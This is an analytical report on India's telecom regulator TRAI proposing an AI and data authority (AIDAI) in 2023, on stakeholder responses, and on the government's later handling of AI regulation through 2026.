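# How India responded to the telecom regulator's 2023 call for an AI authority

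## What TRAI proposed in July 2023 and what force the proposal had

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates phone and internet companies directly, for example by fixing tariffs and service standards, and also advises the central government. On 20 July 2023, in its advisory role, TRAI recommended that the government immediately create an independent statutory authority for artificial intelligence, meaning a public body created by an Act of Parliament that also defines its powers. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI) would cover every sector of the economy. India had no general law on AI at the time, and the government had said in April 2023 that it planned none.

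TRAI advised the Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, on AI at the department's request. A separate ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), leads on AI policy. TRAI is legally distinct from both, but the central government has considerable control over it. Under *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*, the government appoints TRAI's chairperson and up to four other members for terms of at most three years. It can remove them on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest, and can fund TRAI through grants. It can also give TRAI binding written directions on questions of policy, and it alone decides what counts as policy.

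### From a telecom question to a national regulator

DoT's original request, in a letter of 6 June 2019, was a narrow one about how AI and big data could improve service quality, radio spectrum management, and network security and reliability. TRAI held a virtual conference on the subject in August 2020 and published a consultation paper, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector*, on 5 August 2022. In the paper, TRAI acknowledged that DoT's request dealt mainly with telecoms but also invited comments on how the telecom sector could support AI in other sectors.

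In question 11 of the paper's forty, TRAI asked whether India needed an authority to check compliance with AI requirements, either for telecoms and information technology or common to all sectors. In question 12, it asked whether such a body could be set up under an existing law or needed a new one. TRAI had already written, a few pages earlier, that a new body might be necessary and that a new law would probably be needed.

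TRAI received comments from 22 stakeholders, many of whom thought regulation premature, and a counter-comment from one more. The extended deadline for written submissions passed in October 2022, and TRAI held an online open discussion on 17 February 2023. Its final report, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), has the same title as the consultation paper. To convey urgency, TRAI cited ChatGPT in the report as a reason why the debate over regulation had accelerated, and quoted the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Most of the written evidence predated both the letter and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

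TRAI (2023) explained the wider scope in a covering letter to the Secretary of the Ministry of Communications. It wrote that AI would affect healthcare, finance, transport, education and agriculture as well as telecoms, so a framework for telecoms could not stand in isolation. That is a fair argument for common rules, but it does not show that a telecom regulator should design them, and TRAI did not address that point. Of the 21 numbered paragraphs in the report's final list of recommendations, the first twelve concern AI regulation and data governance. The other nine answer DoT's own question and cover matters such as real-time checks on how many SIM cards a person holds, automated detection of spam messages, and AI courses for civil servants.

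### What AIDAI would have done

In its report, TRAI treated AI as a set of widely different technologies that approximate some aspect of human cognition and learning. It divided AIDAI's functions into rule-making, recommendatory and "other".

Under the six items on the rule-making list, AIDAI would frame regulations on AI, define principles of responsible AI and decide which uses each one applies to. It would ensure that the principles were followed at every stage of a system's life, from design through deployment to later refinement. It would also write a model governance framework for organisations and model ethical codes for particular sectors. Finally, it would make any other regulations needed to protect consumers and keep the sector's growth orderly.

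The list of recommendatory functions is twice as long, and most of it concerns data. AIDAI would oversee the digitisation, sharing and monetisation of data across the country and draw up a framework for the ethical use of data by government and companies. It would propose ways to bring state governments, local bodies and private firms into a national data policy, and recommend how government data should reach industry, universities and start-ups. Some of these tasks, such as acting as the "apex body" for data, sound more like executive powers than advice, and TRAI did not explain why it listed them as recommendatory.

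AIDAI's recommendatory functions also included monitoring the enforcement framework for AI applications and making recommendations about it. TRAI's list of functions did not include an explicit power to inspect an AI system, fine its operator or order its withdrawal. A statute could have added those powers, but their absence is a large gap in a proposal that relied so heavily on the need for binding rules. The "other" functions covered regulatory sandboxes (test environments for new products), cooperation with standards bodies, sectoral regulators and foreign regulators, and public awareness.

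Beside AIDAI, TRAI wanted the government to appoint a Multi Stakeholder Body to advise it. Six departments and ministries would have places:

- DoT
- MeitY
- the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting
- the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade
- the Department of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Home Affairs

Besides the departments' representatives, the panel would have four members from industry, two from research institutions, a lawyer, a cyber security expert and up to two others. If each department sent one person, the panel would have at most sixteen members. TRAI reserved no seat for consumer groups, civil society, or the health or finance ministries, although the panel could invite other ministries and state governments when it needed them. TRAI also wanted AIDAI to be required to consult openly on all its regulatory decisions and recommendations, which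 would have given outside groups another way to be heard.

TRAI recommended that MeitY become the administrative ministry for AI, to coordinate central ministries, states and local bodies. It also urged India to work with other governments towards a global agency for the development, standardisation and responsible use of AI. It supported this second proposal by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

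### A credit decision and a chatbot

The duties would follow a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. TRAI reasoned that if every system faced the same mandatory requirements, some firms and start-ups could not afford to comply, and innovation would suffer.

TRAI named credit among the high-risk uses of AI, along with law enforcement, education, employment and healthcare. Under the proposal, a bank that uses AI to accept or refuse loans would have to meet legally binding obligations before it put the system to use. TRAI also warned that data on creditworthiness can reflect the influence of caste, gender and income, so a model trained on it may treat some groups unfairly. On TRAI's sample matrix, all five principles that it borrowed from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) apply to high-risk uses: inclusive growth and well-being;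 human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

Under the matrix, a company that runs a chatbot would have much lighter obligations, limited to transparency and explainability. TRAI did not say what these would involve, but in describing the European Union's draft AI Act it gave the example of making users aware that they are dealing with a machine. There might be no rules for uses with minimal or no risk.

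The contrast is clear in principle, but TRAI left AIDAI the harder task of applying it. TRAI wrote that nobody should deploy a high-risk system without being "fully sure" that it is safe and ethical. No statistical model could meet that standard if a regulator took it literally. TRAI also did not say whether the bank would assess itself or need prior approval. The chatbot's low-risk rating fits poorly with the rest of the report, which cites ChatGPT as having spurred the debate over regulation and lists AI disinformation among the reasons to regulate. TRAI did call the matrix "only suggestive" and left AIDAI to revise it after consultation.

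The European draft, which TRAI described at some length, had a top category of unacceptable uses, including social scoring and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces. TRAI proposed no such category. It put facial recognition among the systems that need strict compliance, which implies that a compliant system could go ahead.

### Why TRAI wanted a central regulator

TRAI had to rule out two easier options, one of which was to leave the matter to industry. TRAI credited existing efforts, such as the ethics initiative of the engineering society IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. But it objected that voluntary codes may lack accountability, that government cannot directly enforce them, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether anyone complies. It also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2020 that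 he did not think any industry had ever successfully regulated itself entirely.

The other option was to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had suggested this in 2021, with an independent advisory council to help the regulators. The United Kingdom was taking a similar approach, in which existing regulators would apply common principles. TRAI answered that AI spans industries and official jurisdictions, and that many of its risks fall outside every existing regulator's remit. Its examples were relationships between humans and machines, biased algorithms, and existential risks from a future superintelligence.

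TRAI's argument against self-regulation is stronger than its jurisdictional one. The jurisdictional argument works for a general-purpose product with no obvious supervisor, but less well for TRAI's leading example, since a bank that refuses a loan already answers to the Reserve Bank of India. TRAI also recorded that the securities regulator had required market firms to report their AI systems since 2019. A gap between regulators might justify a coordinating body or new powers for existing regulators, but TRAI did not compare those remedies with a new authority. It called regulation across sectors "a possible option" in paragraph 2.78, then in the next paragraph found an urgent need for it and said a statutory authority was needed "immediately".

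### Paragraph 2.81: a renamed council and TRAI's own role

AIDAI had a precedent. TRAI's *Regulatory Framework for Promoting Data Economy Through Establishment of Data Centres* (November 2022) had proposed a statutory Data Digitization and Monetization Council. The council would have pushed public bodies to digitise their records, set policy for sharing data and earning money from it, defined how AI could process that data, and drawn up a framework for data ethics. TRAI added that too many statutory bodies cause confusion, and that the council's work "can be entrusted to TRAI" by amending the TRAI Act.

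Eight months later, in paragraph 2.81 of the AI report, TRAI said that the council, which the government had not created, should now be called AIDAI. It repeated its point about too many bodies and again proposed amending the TRAI Act so that it could do the council's work itself. It now wrote that "organically the work of AIDAI should be entrusted to TRAI", where it had earlier written "can".

TRAI repeated this wording from its analysis in the final list of recommendations, at paragraph 4.4, where it formally "recommends" the arrangement. The press release of the same day left it out. TRAI (2023) listed AIDAI's functions there, along with the advisory panel and MeitY's role, but mentioned neither the renamed council nor its own candidacy. The release covers only "salient features", so the omission may not have been deliberate, but anyone who relied on it would have pictured a new and separate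 regulator. The trade press report *TRAI recommends formation of independent authority to regulate AI* did mention the arrangement.

In paragraphs 4.3 and 4.4, TRAI asks for an independent statutory authority and then asks to do that authority's work itself. These requests are consistent if "independent" means what it meant when the government created TRAI. The statement of reasons attached to the 1997 bill gives statutory status as the way to let the regulator work "in a truly independent manner". On that reading, TRAI was proposing an AI regulator with the same independence as the telecom regulator, which is not at arm's length from ministers because the government makes its appointments and can give it binding policy directions.

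TRAI had wanted the old council to include representatives of DoT, MeitY, and the central and state governments, and it quoted that passage in 2023 without revising it. It never said who would sit on AIDAI. A small amendment would not have been enough to turn TRAI into an AI regulator. Under the TRAI Act, its powers to demand information and issue directions apply to telecom service providers, which leaves out hospitals, banks and most software companies. The fine for defying a direction is at most 100,000 rupees for a first offence. Members can qualify through expertise in fields including telecommunications, finance and law, but not computing or data.

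MeitY's role in the proposal is even less clear. If TRAI did AIDAI's work, a regulator that advises DoT on telecoms would make the rules for a subject under MeitY's administration. TRAI did not say whether DoT or MeitY would then issue policy directions for the government. MeitY's draft data policy of May 2022 had also planned an India Data Management Office under the ministry's control, and TRAI argued that an independent statutory body could do that office's work better. MeitY would therefore have lost control of a project it had already designed, even though it would have been named the administrative ministry.

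### What the government had to do with the advice

TRAI's regulatory decisions bind telecom companies, but Section 11 of the TRAI Act states that its recommendations do not bind the government. If the government provisionally concludes that it cannot accept a recommendation or wants to change it, it must send the recommendation back to TRAI, a step known as a back-reference. TRAI may then reply within fifteen days, either maintaining or revising its advice, after which the government makes the final decision.

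In practice the exchange can take longer. DoT received TRAI's recommendations on telecom network authorisations in February 2025 and sent parts of them back in July. TRAI replied about six weeks later.

The procedure is weak for a proposal like AIDAI because the government has no deadline for reaching its provisional view. Until it reaches one, it has no duty to refer anything back, and a recommendation can stay under review indefinitely. TRAI's chairman still described the AI recommendations as under review in August 2025, according to The Tribune's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review, MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*. Section 11 may also not cover the whole proposal. The broadest of the matters on which TRAI may make recommendations is anything "relatable to telecommunication industry in general", which may not include a regulator for medical or banking software.

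DoT could not have created AIDAI just by accepting the proposal, because a new statutory authority needs an Act of Parliament. Amending the law to give AIDAI's work to TRAI would also have required an Act. The government would have had to decide which ministry was responsible, draft a bill and get it through both houses.

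## How industry, civil society and commentators responded

Industry made its fullest arguments about an AI regulator in response to TRAI's 2022 consultation, before TRAI had recommended one. *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022) was a joint submission from Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, and the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body that Nasscom set up. It is dated 4 November, as is the submission from the mobile operator Reliance Jio (2022). The Cellular Operators Association of India, COAI (2022), responded three days later. All of them opposed a new AI regulator, but they wanted different alternatives.

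### What companies asked for in 2022

Respondents disagreed about whether to define AI. Jio accepted NITI Aayog's definition, under which AI is a group of technologies that let machines imitate the human abilities to sense, understand and act. It also did not object to the main alternative definitions. COAI preferred to leave the definition to the market while the technology was still changing.

Nasscom and DSCI argued that a law should define the product it governs rather than AI in general. For example, rules for self-driving cars should reward safe driving and penalise unsafe driving, and need not settle whether the car counts as AI. They warned that a broad definition could catch ordinary software. They also repeated the criticism that the general definition in the European Union's draft AI Act added little clarity, because a list of applications in the annexes actually determined the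 law's scope. In a later summary, DSCI described the problem of definition as the centre of the submission.

Jio and COAI both thought legislation was premature and likely to stifle innovation. Their submissions used the same sentence to say so and shared other passages, so they are weak evidence of two independent opinions. Both asked TRAI to delay its recommendations until India had a law on personal data and a framework for non-personal data. COAI wanted no compliance requirements for the industry.

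Nasscom and DSCI instead proposed that India start with a data protection law, then use a single method of risk assessment to find the high-risk uses of AI in every sector, and then check whether existing laws already covered them. Any remaining gaps could justify narrow new rules, though self-regulation might be enough for some.

Nasscom and DSCI also saw a need for an independent "nodal" office to coordinate ministries. TRAI's consultation paper had listed 14 separate government AI initiatives. The office would bring such efforts together, run joint consultations and encourage research and skills. The two bodies took no final position on whether the office would need a new law.

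Jio wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with advice from a non-statutory "Multi-Stakeholder Body" of independent experts. The experts would write principles for responsible AI, watch for new technologies and help regulators identify risks. COAI accepted a similar body, but only at a later stage and with every sector of the economy represented.

Jio was more open to formal powers over data. It proposed an executive body, under either the expert committee or a data protection authority, to control access to shared pools of data. The body would release data only for sovereign, social or economic welfare purposes, and check that the recipient could keep it secure.

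### What TRAI took from the comments

TRAI summarised the comments without naming anyone, but some of the commenters are easy to recognise. For example, Nasscom and DSCI had written almost exactly what TRAI attributed to one stakeholder, who wanted a coordination mechanism instead of a regulatory body and thought the proposed tasks were the same as those of MeitY's planned India Data Management Office.

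A few of the unnamed stakeholders were more open to a central institution. Some agreed that a new authority could also oversee the collection and storage of data. One wanted a common body for all sectors, and another suggested a "legally authorised Nodal Entity" to help different systems work together. TRAI had some support for a cross-sector body, but much less than for waiting.

TRAI accepted much of the industry's advice on method. It adopted a risk-based approach, put principles ahead of a precise definition and agreed that a data protection law was essential. But its working definition was still broad enough to raise Nasscom and DSCI's worry that ordinary software could be covered. That worry is more serious for AIDAI than for a law on driving, because the definition of "AI" would determine what AIDAI could regulate.

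TRAI did not follow the industry's advice on institutions, even where it credited the industry with an idea. It wrote that it was proposing its advisory panel "as suggested by many stakeholders", but Jio had suggested a panel to advise existing regulators so that India would not need a special regulator for AI. TRAI proposed that the panel advise the kind of regulator Jio had opposed.

### Reactions after July 2023

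Nasscom objected within days. In comments to the Economic Times, its head of public policy, Ashish Aggarwal, accepted that AI needed supervision but called TRAI's intervention disjointed and disproportionate. He warned that more laws or statutory bodies could create avoidable uncertainty. Storyboard18, which relayed his comments on 24 July in *AI regulations* (2023), described "fierce opposition" from the technology industry but named no other critic.

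Nasscom instead proposed updating existing regulation and enforcement capacity for the large-scale use of AI, according to the trade press report *TRAI recommends formation of independent authority to regulate AI*. This fits Nasscom's 2022 advice to look for gaps in current law before adding to it.

In an editorial of 1 August, *Risk-based framework* (2023), the newspaper Business Standard supported sorting AI systems by risk and considered this more crucial for India than establishing AIDAI. It reported that unnamed experts had cautioned against a centralised regulator. It also feared that strict rules would keep young firms out of the market and leave established giants dominant. That concern supports keeping duties light for small firms, but it is a weak reason to avoid a central regulator, since several sector regulators could together impose the same costs.

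Some law firms were more welcoming. In *Trai's New Strategies On AI And Big Data* (2023), Khaitan & Co called the recommendations timely and urged prompt action. It was judging the whole report, including the parts on telecom networks and skills, and did not mention that TRAI wanted to do AIDAI's work itself. Majmudar & Partners mentioned this in a summary for the legal directory Legal 500. It approved of the risk-based approach as a balance between innovation and safety, but took no position on whether TRAI should do AIDAI's work.

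Two later research papers place the proposal in a wider disagreement about whether India needed AI rules, though neither evaluates AIDAI in doing so. Vipra (2025), in *Towards AI sovereignty*, sets TRAI's call beside MeitY's statement to Parliament three months earlier that it was not planning to regulate AI. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, were still asking whether the country needed new AI regulations 16 months after TRAI had called them urgent.

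The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in The Wire about the government's AI guidelines of November 2025 and recalled that it had asked for binding duties for high-risk AI systems. TRAI wanted those too, but the foundation's request does not show that it wanted a telecom regulator to write them.

### The telecom regulator's remit

COAI came closest to questioning whether AI fell within TRAI's remit. It told TRAI in 2022 that AI was a wider computing capability rather than a telecom service, and that some of the consultation's questions belonged in a national AI policy. Nasscom and DSCI complained more mildly that some questions had no clear link to telecom policy. They also warned against overemphasising networks, since AI also needs data and talent.

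These comments came too early to be objections to AIDAI itself. COAI mainly wanted to avoid special rules for telecom companies. Aggarwal may have been referring to TRAI's remit when he called the intervention "disjointed", but he does not explain the word in the published comments.

TRAI and COAI agreed that AI reaches far beyond telecoms. COAI concluded that the telecom regulator should therefore not deal with AI, while TRAI concluded that it should propose a framework for every sector. TRAI's position is defensible as advice, since the government was free to reject it. COAI's objection is much stronger against TRAI's bid to do AIDAI's work itself, because TRAI's reasons for the bid have no bearing on whether it could judge an AI system used in medicine or lending.

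### Timing

Nasscom and DSCI, Jio and COAI all told TRAI that a new regulator or new legislation would be premature. COAI argued that the use of AI in telecoms was too recent to carry any risk of market failure. That is hard to reconcile with its remark, in the same submission, that companies across the industry were using AI and developing new uses every day.

TRAI replied that India was already using digital technology to deliver public services on a very large scale, which made it more important to limit the risks. It also pointed to ChatGPT, which appeared after these submissions. Both points weaken the claim that AI was too immature to regulate.

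Nasscom and DSCI wanted TRAI to establish where existing laws fell short before anyone wrote new ones, and suggested a detailed look at the laws on finance and health. TRAI did not answer this point or test its claim about gaps between regulators against those laws. Its case for urgency therefore better supports looking into the matter quickly than creating a statutory authority "immediately".

The request to wait for a data protection law lost much of its force soon afterwards, because Parliament passed one in August 2023.

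### Overlap with other regulators

The industry bodies and Jio worried about duplication, but of different institutions. Jio wanted any AI governance system to leave sector regulators' powers untouched. Nasscom and DSCI were concerned about overlap with the India Data Management Office. COAI thought the planned data protection law would deal with many of the data questions, and warned that overlapping institutions would add avoidable costs.

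A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, would have answered to the Reserve Bank of India for its lending, to a data protection regulator for its use of personal data, and to AIDAI for the AI system. TRAI also disliked having too many bodies, but it proposed to take on AIDAI's work itself. India would have needed one fewer new organisation, but the bank would still have faced the same three sets of rules.

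AIDAI could have collaborated with sector regulators, but TRAI did not say whose rule would prevail if AIDAI and the Reserve Bank disagreed about a credit model. TRAI's list of AIDAI's functions requires data sharing to comply with privacy law but does not mention the data protection regulator that would enforce it.

### Independence from government

None of these critics objected that AIDAI would be too close to the government. Nasscom and DSCI had asked for independence in 2022, but for their coordinating office and the future data protection authority. Business Standard and Majmudar & Partners both described AIDAI as independent and then reported that TRAI wanted to do AIDAI's work, but neither commented on the government's control over TRAI.

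TRAI's reasoning was still open to the objection, because it explained the need for independence mainly in terms of data. States, local bodies and private firms all hold data that AI developers could use, and TRAI argued that only an independent authority could bring these owners together under common rules. This argument supports creating a trusted broker, but it has little to do with whether a regulator can restrain the government that appoints it.

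TRAI itself had warned that AI gives governments new ways to track individuals, and that without comprehensive regulation such tools would weaken free speech and privacy. If TRAI had taken on AIDAI's work, a central police agency that wanted to use facial recognition would have answered to a regulator whose members the central government appoints. TRAI proposed no change to the rules for appointing or removing its members.

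## What the government did with the recommendation

Fifteen weeks before TRAI asked for an AI law, the government said it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). Shyam Singh Yadav had asked in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, what steps the government was taking to regulate the growth of AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, then minister for both IT and telecoms, gave the government's written reply on 5 April 2023.

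Vaishnaw listed the risks of AI as biased decisions, invasions of privacy, opaque systems and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm. His remedy was for government agencies to standardise responsible AI and promote good practice, and he pointed to NITI Aayog's papers on the subject. He also called AI a strategic field that would boost entrepreneurship, as Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported. He did not explain why voluntary practice would be enough to contain the risks.

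A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, had urged the government to regulate AI immediately and to prevent monopolies. In an open letter, he and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences and of millions of jobs at risk. Telematics Wire's *India* presented Vaishnaw's statement as a response to the letter. That is doubtful, because members of the Lok Sabha must submit such questions about two weeks in advance. The letter does show that Indian technology companies were not united against regulation, despite what Nasscom told TRAI.

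TRAI sent its recommendations in July to the Ministry of Communications, which Vaishnaw also headed. He ran both ministries until June 2024, when Jyotiraditya Scindia took over communications, so for almost a year one minister could have decided which ministry should handle the proposal.

### The formal file

The government has announced no decision on the AI recommendations. An undated status list on TRAI's website, still online in April 2026, shows them as "Under consideration of Government". The list covers 32 sets of recommendations issued between October 2019 and March 2024:

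| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 |
| Partially accepted | 13 |
| Not accepted | 3 |
| Closed | 4 |
| Under consideration | 6 |

A long wait is not unusual. TRAI's February 2020 advice on mergers of telecom licences has the same status as the AI report. But the government sometimes openly rejects TRAI's advice. It did not accept a 2020 report on internet traffic management and a multi-stakeholder body for net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike. It closed a file on cloud services after DoT passed the issue to MeitY. DoT could have passed AIDAI to MeitY too, but the list records no such transfer.

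The latest dated statement on file is from TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, in an August 2025 interview with the news agency ANI that Lokmat Times carried. He cited MeitY's projects with universities and research bodies on how to test whether AI is trustworthy as a sign that the government was taking AI seriously. Those projects could be useful to a regulator, but they do not create the one TRAI requested.

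A week later, DoT returned part of an older TRAI report on data centres, issued almost three years earlier in November 2022. That report had proposed the Data Digitization and Monetization Council, AIDAI's forerunner. According to TRAI's *Response to DoT's Back Reference dated 29.08.2025* (2025), DoT asked TRAI to reconsider only two recommendations, 6.39 and 6.40.

Both recommendations concern the identity records that telecom companies collect from customers. TRAI wanted customers to be able to share these records by consent, for example when they move a phone number to another operator. DoT objected that this conflicted with the existing process for moving numbers. According to *TRAI reworks data-sharing proposal for telecom KYC* (Nagar, 2025), TRAI revised the first recommendation to cover more uses. The second would eventually connect telecom data to the consent system that banks use.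 TRAI stood by it because DoT had given no specific reason for rejecting it.

The fate of the council is less clear because DoT has published no decision that settles it. TRAI's status list marks the 2022 report as partially accepted without identifying which parts. DoT did not send the proposal for a council back for reconsideration, which it would have had to do before rejecting it. So DoT may have accepted the idea in principle, left it undecided or treated it as a matter for MeitY.

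On 30 October 2026, TRAI published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. They are meant to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines, MeitY's non-statutory national framework, consistently in telecoms, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Comments were due by 27 November, but TRAI's *What's New* page lists an extension dated 26 November. TRAI has not withdrawn its 2023 proposal, but it is now working within the model it argued against, in which each regulator applies common principles to its own industry.

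### The Digital India Act

In 2023 MeitY had a different plan, which was to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act), the main law on online services, with a Digital India Act. The telecom operator TTL (2022) had told TRAI that this bill and the planned data protection bill should together provide the legal framework for AI.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, presented the plan at a public consultation in Bengaluru in March 2023. It included accountability for algorithms and a legal and institutional framework for testing high-risk AI systems. Vaishnaw's statement a month later therefore ruled out only a separate law on AI, since his ministry was considering AI provisions in a wider law.

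In June 2023, about six weeks before TRAI reported, Chandrasekhar said that the government would regulate AI, like other new technologies, through the "prism of user harm". Such a law would apply when a person is harmed online, whatever technology caused the harm. TRAI's approach would instead place duties on an AI system's operator before anyone uses the system. A user-harm law could deal with a deepfake that ruins someone's reputation, but it would work less well for a refused loan, because the applicant may never learn that a model was involved or that it treated other people differently.

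The proposed Digital India Act did not reach Parliament. MeitY's January 2025 report on AI governance still referred to it as proposed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on MeitY report on AI governance guidelines development*. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a July 2026 column for the privacy association IAPP, Nadkarni suggested that an AI law might still become part of the long-delayed overhaul of the IT Act.

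### The advisory of March 2024

Without a new law, MeitY relied on the existing IT Act, which protects "intermediaries", such as social media platforms, from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, intermediaries must follow the due diligence duties in the Act and in the IT Rules of 2021. MeitY issues advisories to tell companies how it interprets those duties.

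On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory that went much further than interpreting the rules. The ministry told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. They also had to label the models' output as possibly unreliable, make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections, and report back within 15 days. A week earlier, Chandrasekhar had alleged that an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist broke the IT Rules.

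Technology founders and investors reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* also recorded concern about over-regulation. Chandrasekhar responded within days that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt, although the advisory made no such distinction. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement.

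The permission requirement had a weak legal basis. The IT Act lets the government set due diligence duties for intermediaries, but it does not create a licensing system for AI models. A company that ignored the advisory would have risked a court dispute with the government over whether it had lost safe harbour. Few companies want such a dispute, so an advisory can change their behaviour even when its legal force is doubtful.

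MeitY's first version was also stricter on chatbots than anything TRAI had proposed. TRAI's sample matrix required only that they be transparent and explainable, and MeitY's second version ended up close to that. Critics of AIDAI had warned that a central regulator would burden young companies, but MeitY raised the same fear without one. TRAI's proposal would at least have required AIDAI to consult openly before making such a rule.

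The use of safe harbour to delay products continued after 2024. In mid-2026 MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its new optional usernames feature should not lead to action under the safe harbour rules. It also asked the company to hold back the Indian launch until MeitY had finished consulting. The feature has little to do with AI, but Nadkarni noted that the episode raised the question of whether safe harbour had become a way to approve products before launch.

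### Rules on synthetic content

The government turned to binding rules for deepfakes and other synthetic content. In February 2026 it amended the IT Rules to define AI-generated and AI-altered material that appears real. The definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must remove such content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The general limit had been 36 hours.

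The amended rules also require platforms to use technical measures against unlawful AI content. Lawful synthetic content must carry a clear label and traceable metadata. Ministers told Parliament in July 2026 that a platform that does not comply loses safe harbour (*AI Safe Harbour Rules*, 2026).

These duties have a much firmer legal basis than the advisory, because the IT Act allows the government to make rules. But they don't give anyone the job that TRAI had in mind for AIDAI. A platform that loses safe harbour can be sued or prosecuted under other laws, usually after the harm has happened, but it is not automatically fined. The amendments deal with content on platforms and set no standard for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

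A chatbot may fall outside the rules for intermediaries. In July 2026, the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, answered that it depends on the nature of the service and what it does. A service that hosts other people's AI images looks like an intermediary, but one that writes its own answers may not be. A service that isn't an intermediary has no safe harbour, so MeitY can't use its main threat, which is to take that protection away. The company might then be directly liable for what its chatbot writes, but under general law rather than under duties designed for AI.

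MeitY has proposed going further, with draft changes to the IT Rules that would require labels to stay visible for the full length of a video. The changes would also strengthen platforms' compliance with government advisories, according to Nair's *India Pushes AI Content Rule Deadline, Boosts Digital Oversight*. That could give future advisories some of the legal force that the March 2024 advisory lacked. MeitY extended the consultation to 7 May 2026, and in July The Pioneer still described the labelling change as a proposal.

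### Ministers' answers on an AI law

After TRAI's report, ministers stopped saying that they were not considering a law, but they did not promise one. In December 2023, three MPs asked about plans and policies for AI. Chandrasekhar replied in MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023) that the country needed a framework with guardrails for ethical and safe use. He cited the IT Act, the IT Rules and the new data protection law but did not mention TRAI. He repeated Vaishnaw's April list of AI's risks almost word for word but left out the sentence that ruled out a law.

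In July 2024 two MPs asked how the government was regulating AI across sectors, the subject of TRAI's proposal. In MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Prasada again cited the IT Rules and the data protection law. He added that the government had set up an advisory group on an India-specific regulatory framework, with members from government, industry and universities. The group's tasks included writing ethical guidelines suited to India and guarding against "user harms", the idea behind the Digital India Act. The group gave the government a source of advice on regulation other than TRAI.

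Rajeev Shukla asked in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 6 December 2024 whether the government was planning a law on AI and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw's statement, in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), covers India's place in international AI rankings, the IT Rules, the data protection law and the advisory group, but does not say whether a law was planned. Five days later he told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of a new law but that it would take a lot of consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

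By 19 December 2025, the government had moved back towards refusing the recommendation. It told the Rajya Sabha that it could rely on existing laws and industry regulators, and that India did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) mentioned this statement when it reported the later change.

Relying on sector regulators has produced some results. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems bought from other companies. Nadkarni reported that the draft applies to banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies. It partly covers TRAI's example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. It supports the industry's argument that existing regulators could act, though it came almost three years after TRAI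 called the need urgent.

By then the government was changing its mind about a law. In April 2026 a newly formed inter-ministerial group was preparing to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). In a June interview with the Press Trust of India, Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because AI had transformed the world since the IT Act of 2000. *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) described this as a reversal of Vaishnaw's 2023 reply. The Act's age does not explain the timing, since it was already 23 years old when he ruled out a law.

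S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said on 3 July that existing law had so far been adequate for early problems such as deepfakes, but that it was probably time to look at separate legislation. Six days later he announced that MeitY would consult interested groups and begin drafting. He also noted that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now restricting access to some of the most advanced models, as Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported.

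On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. The paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). But Vaishnaw also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, combining legal duties with technical tools. He added that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). TRAI had been much more sceptical of leaving this to industry.

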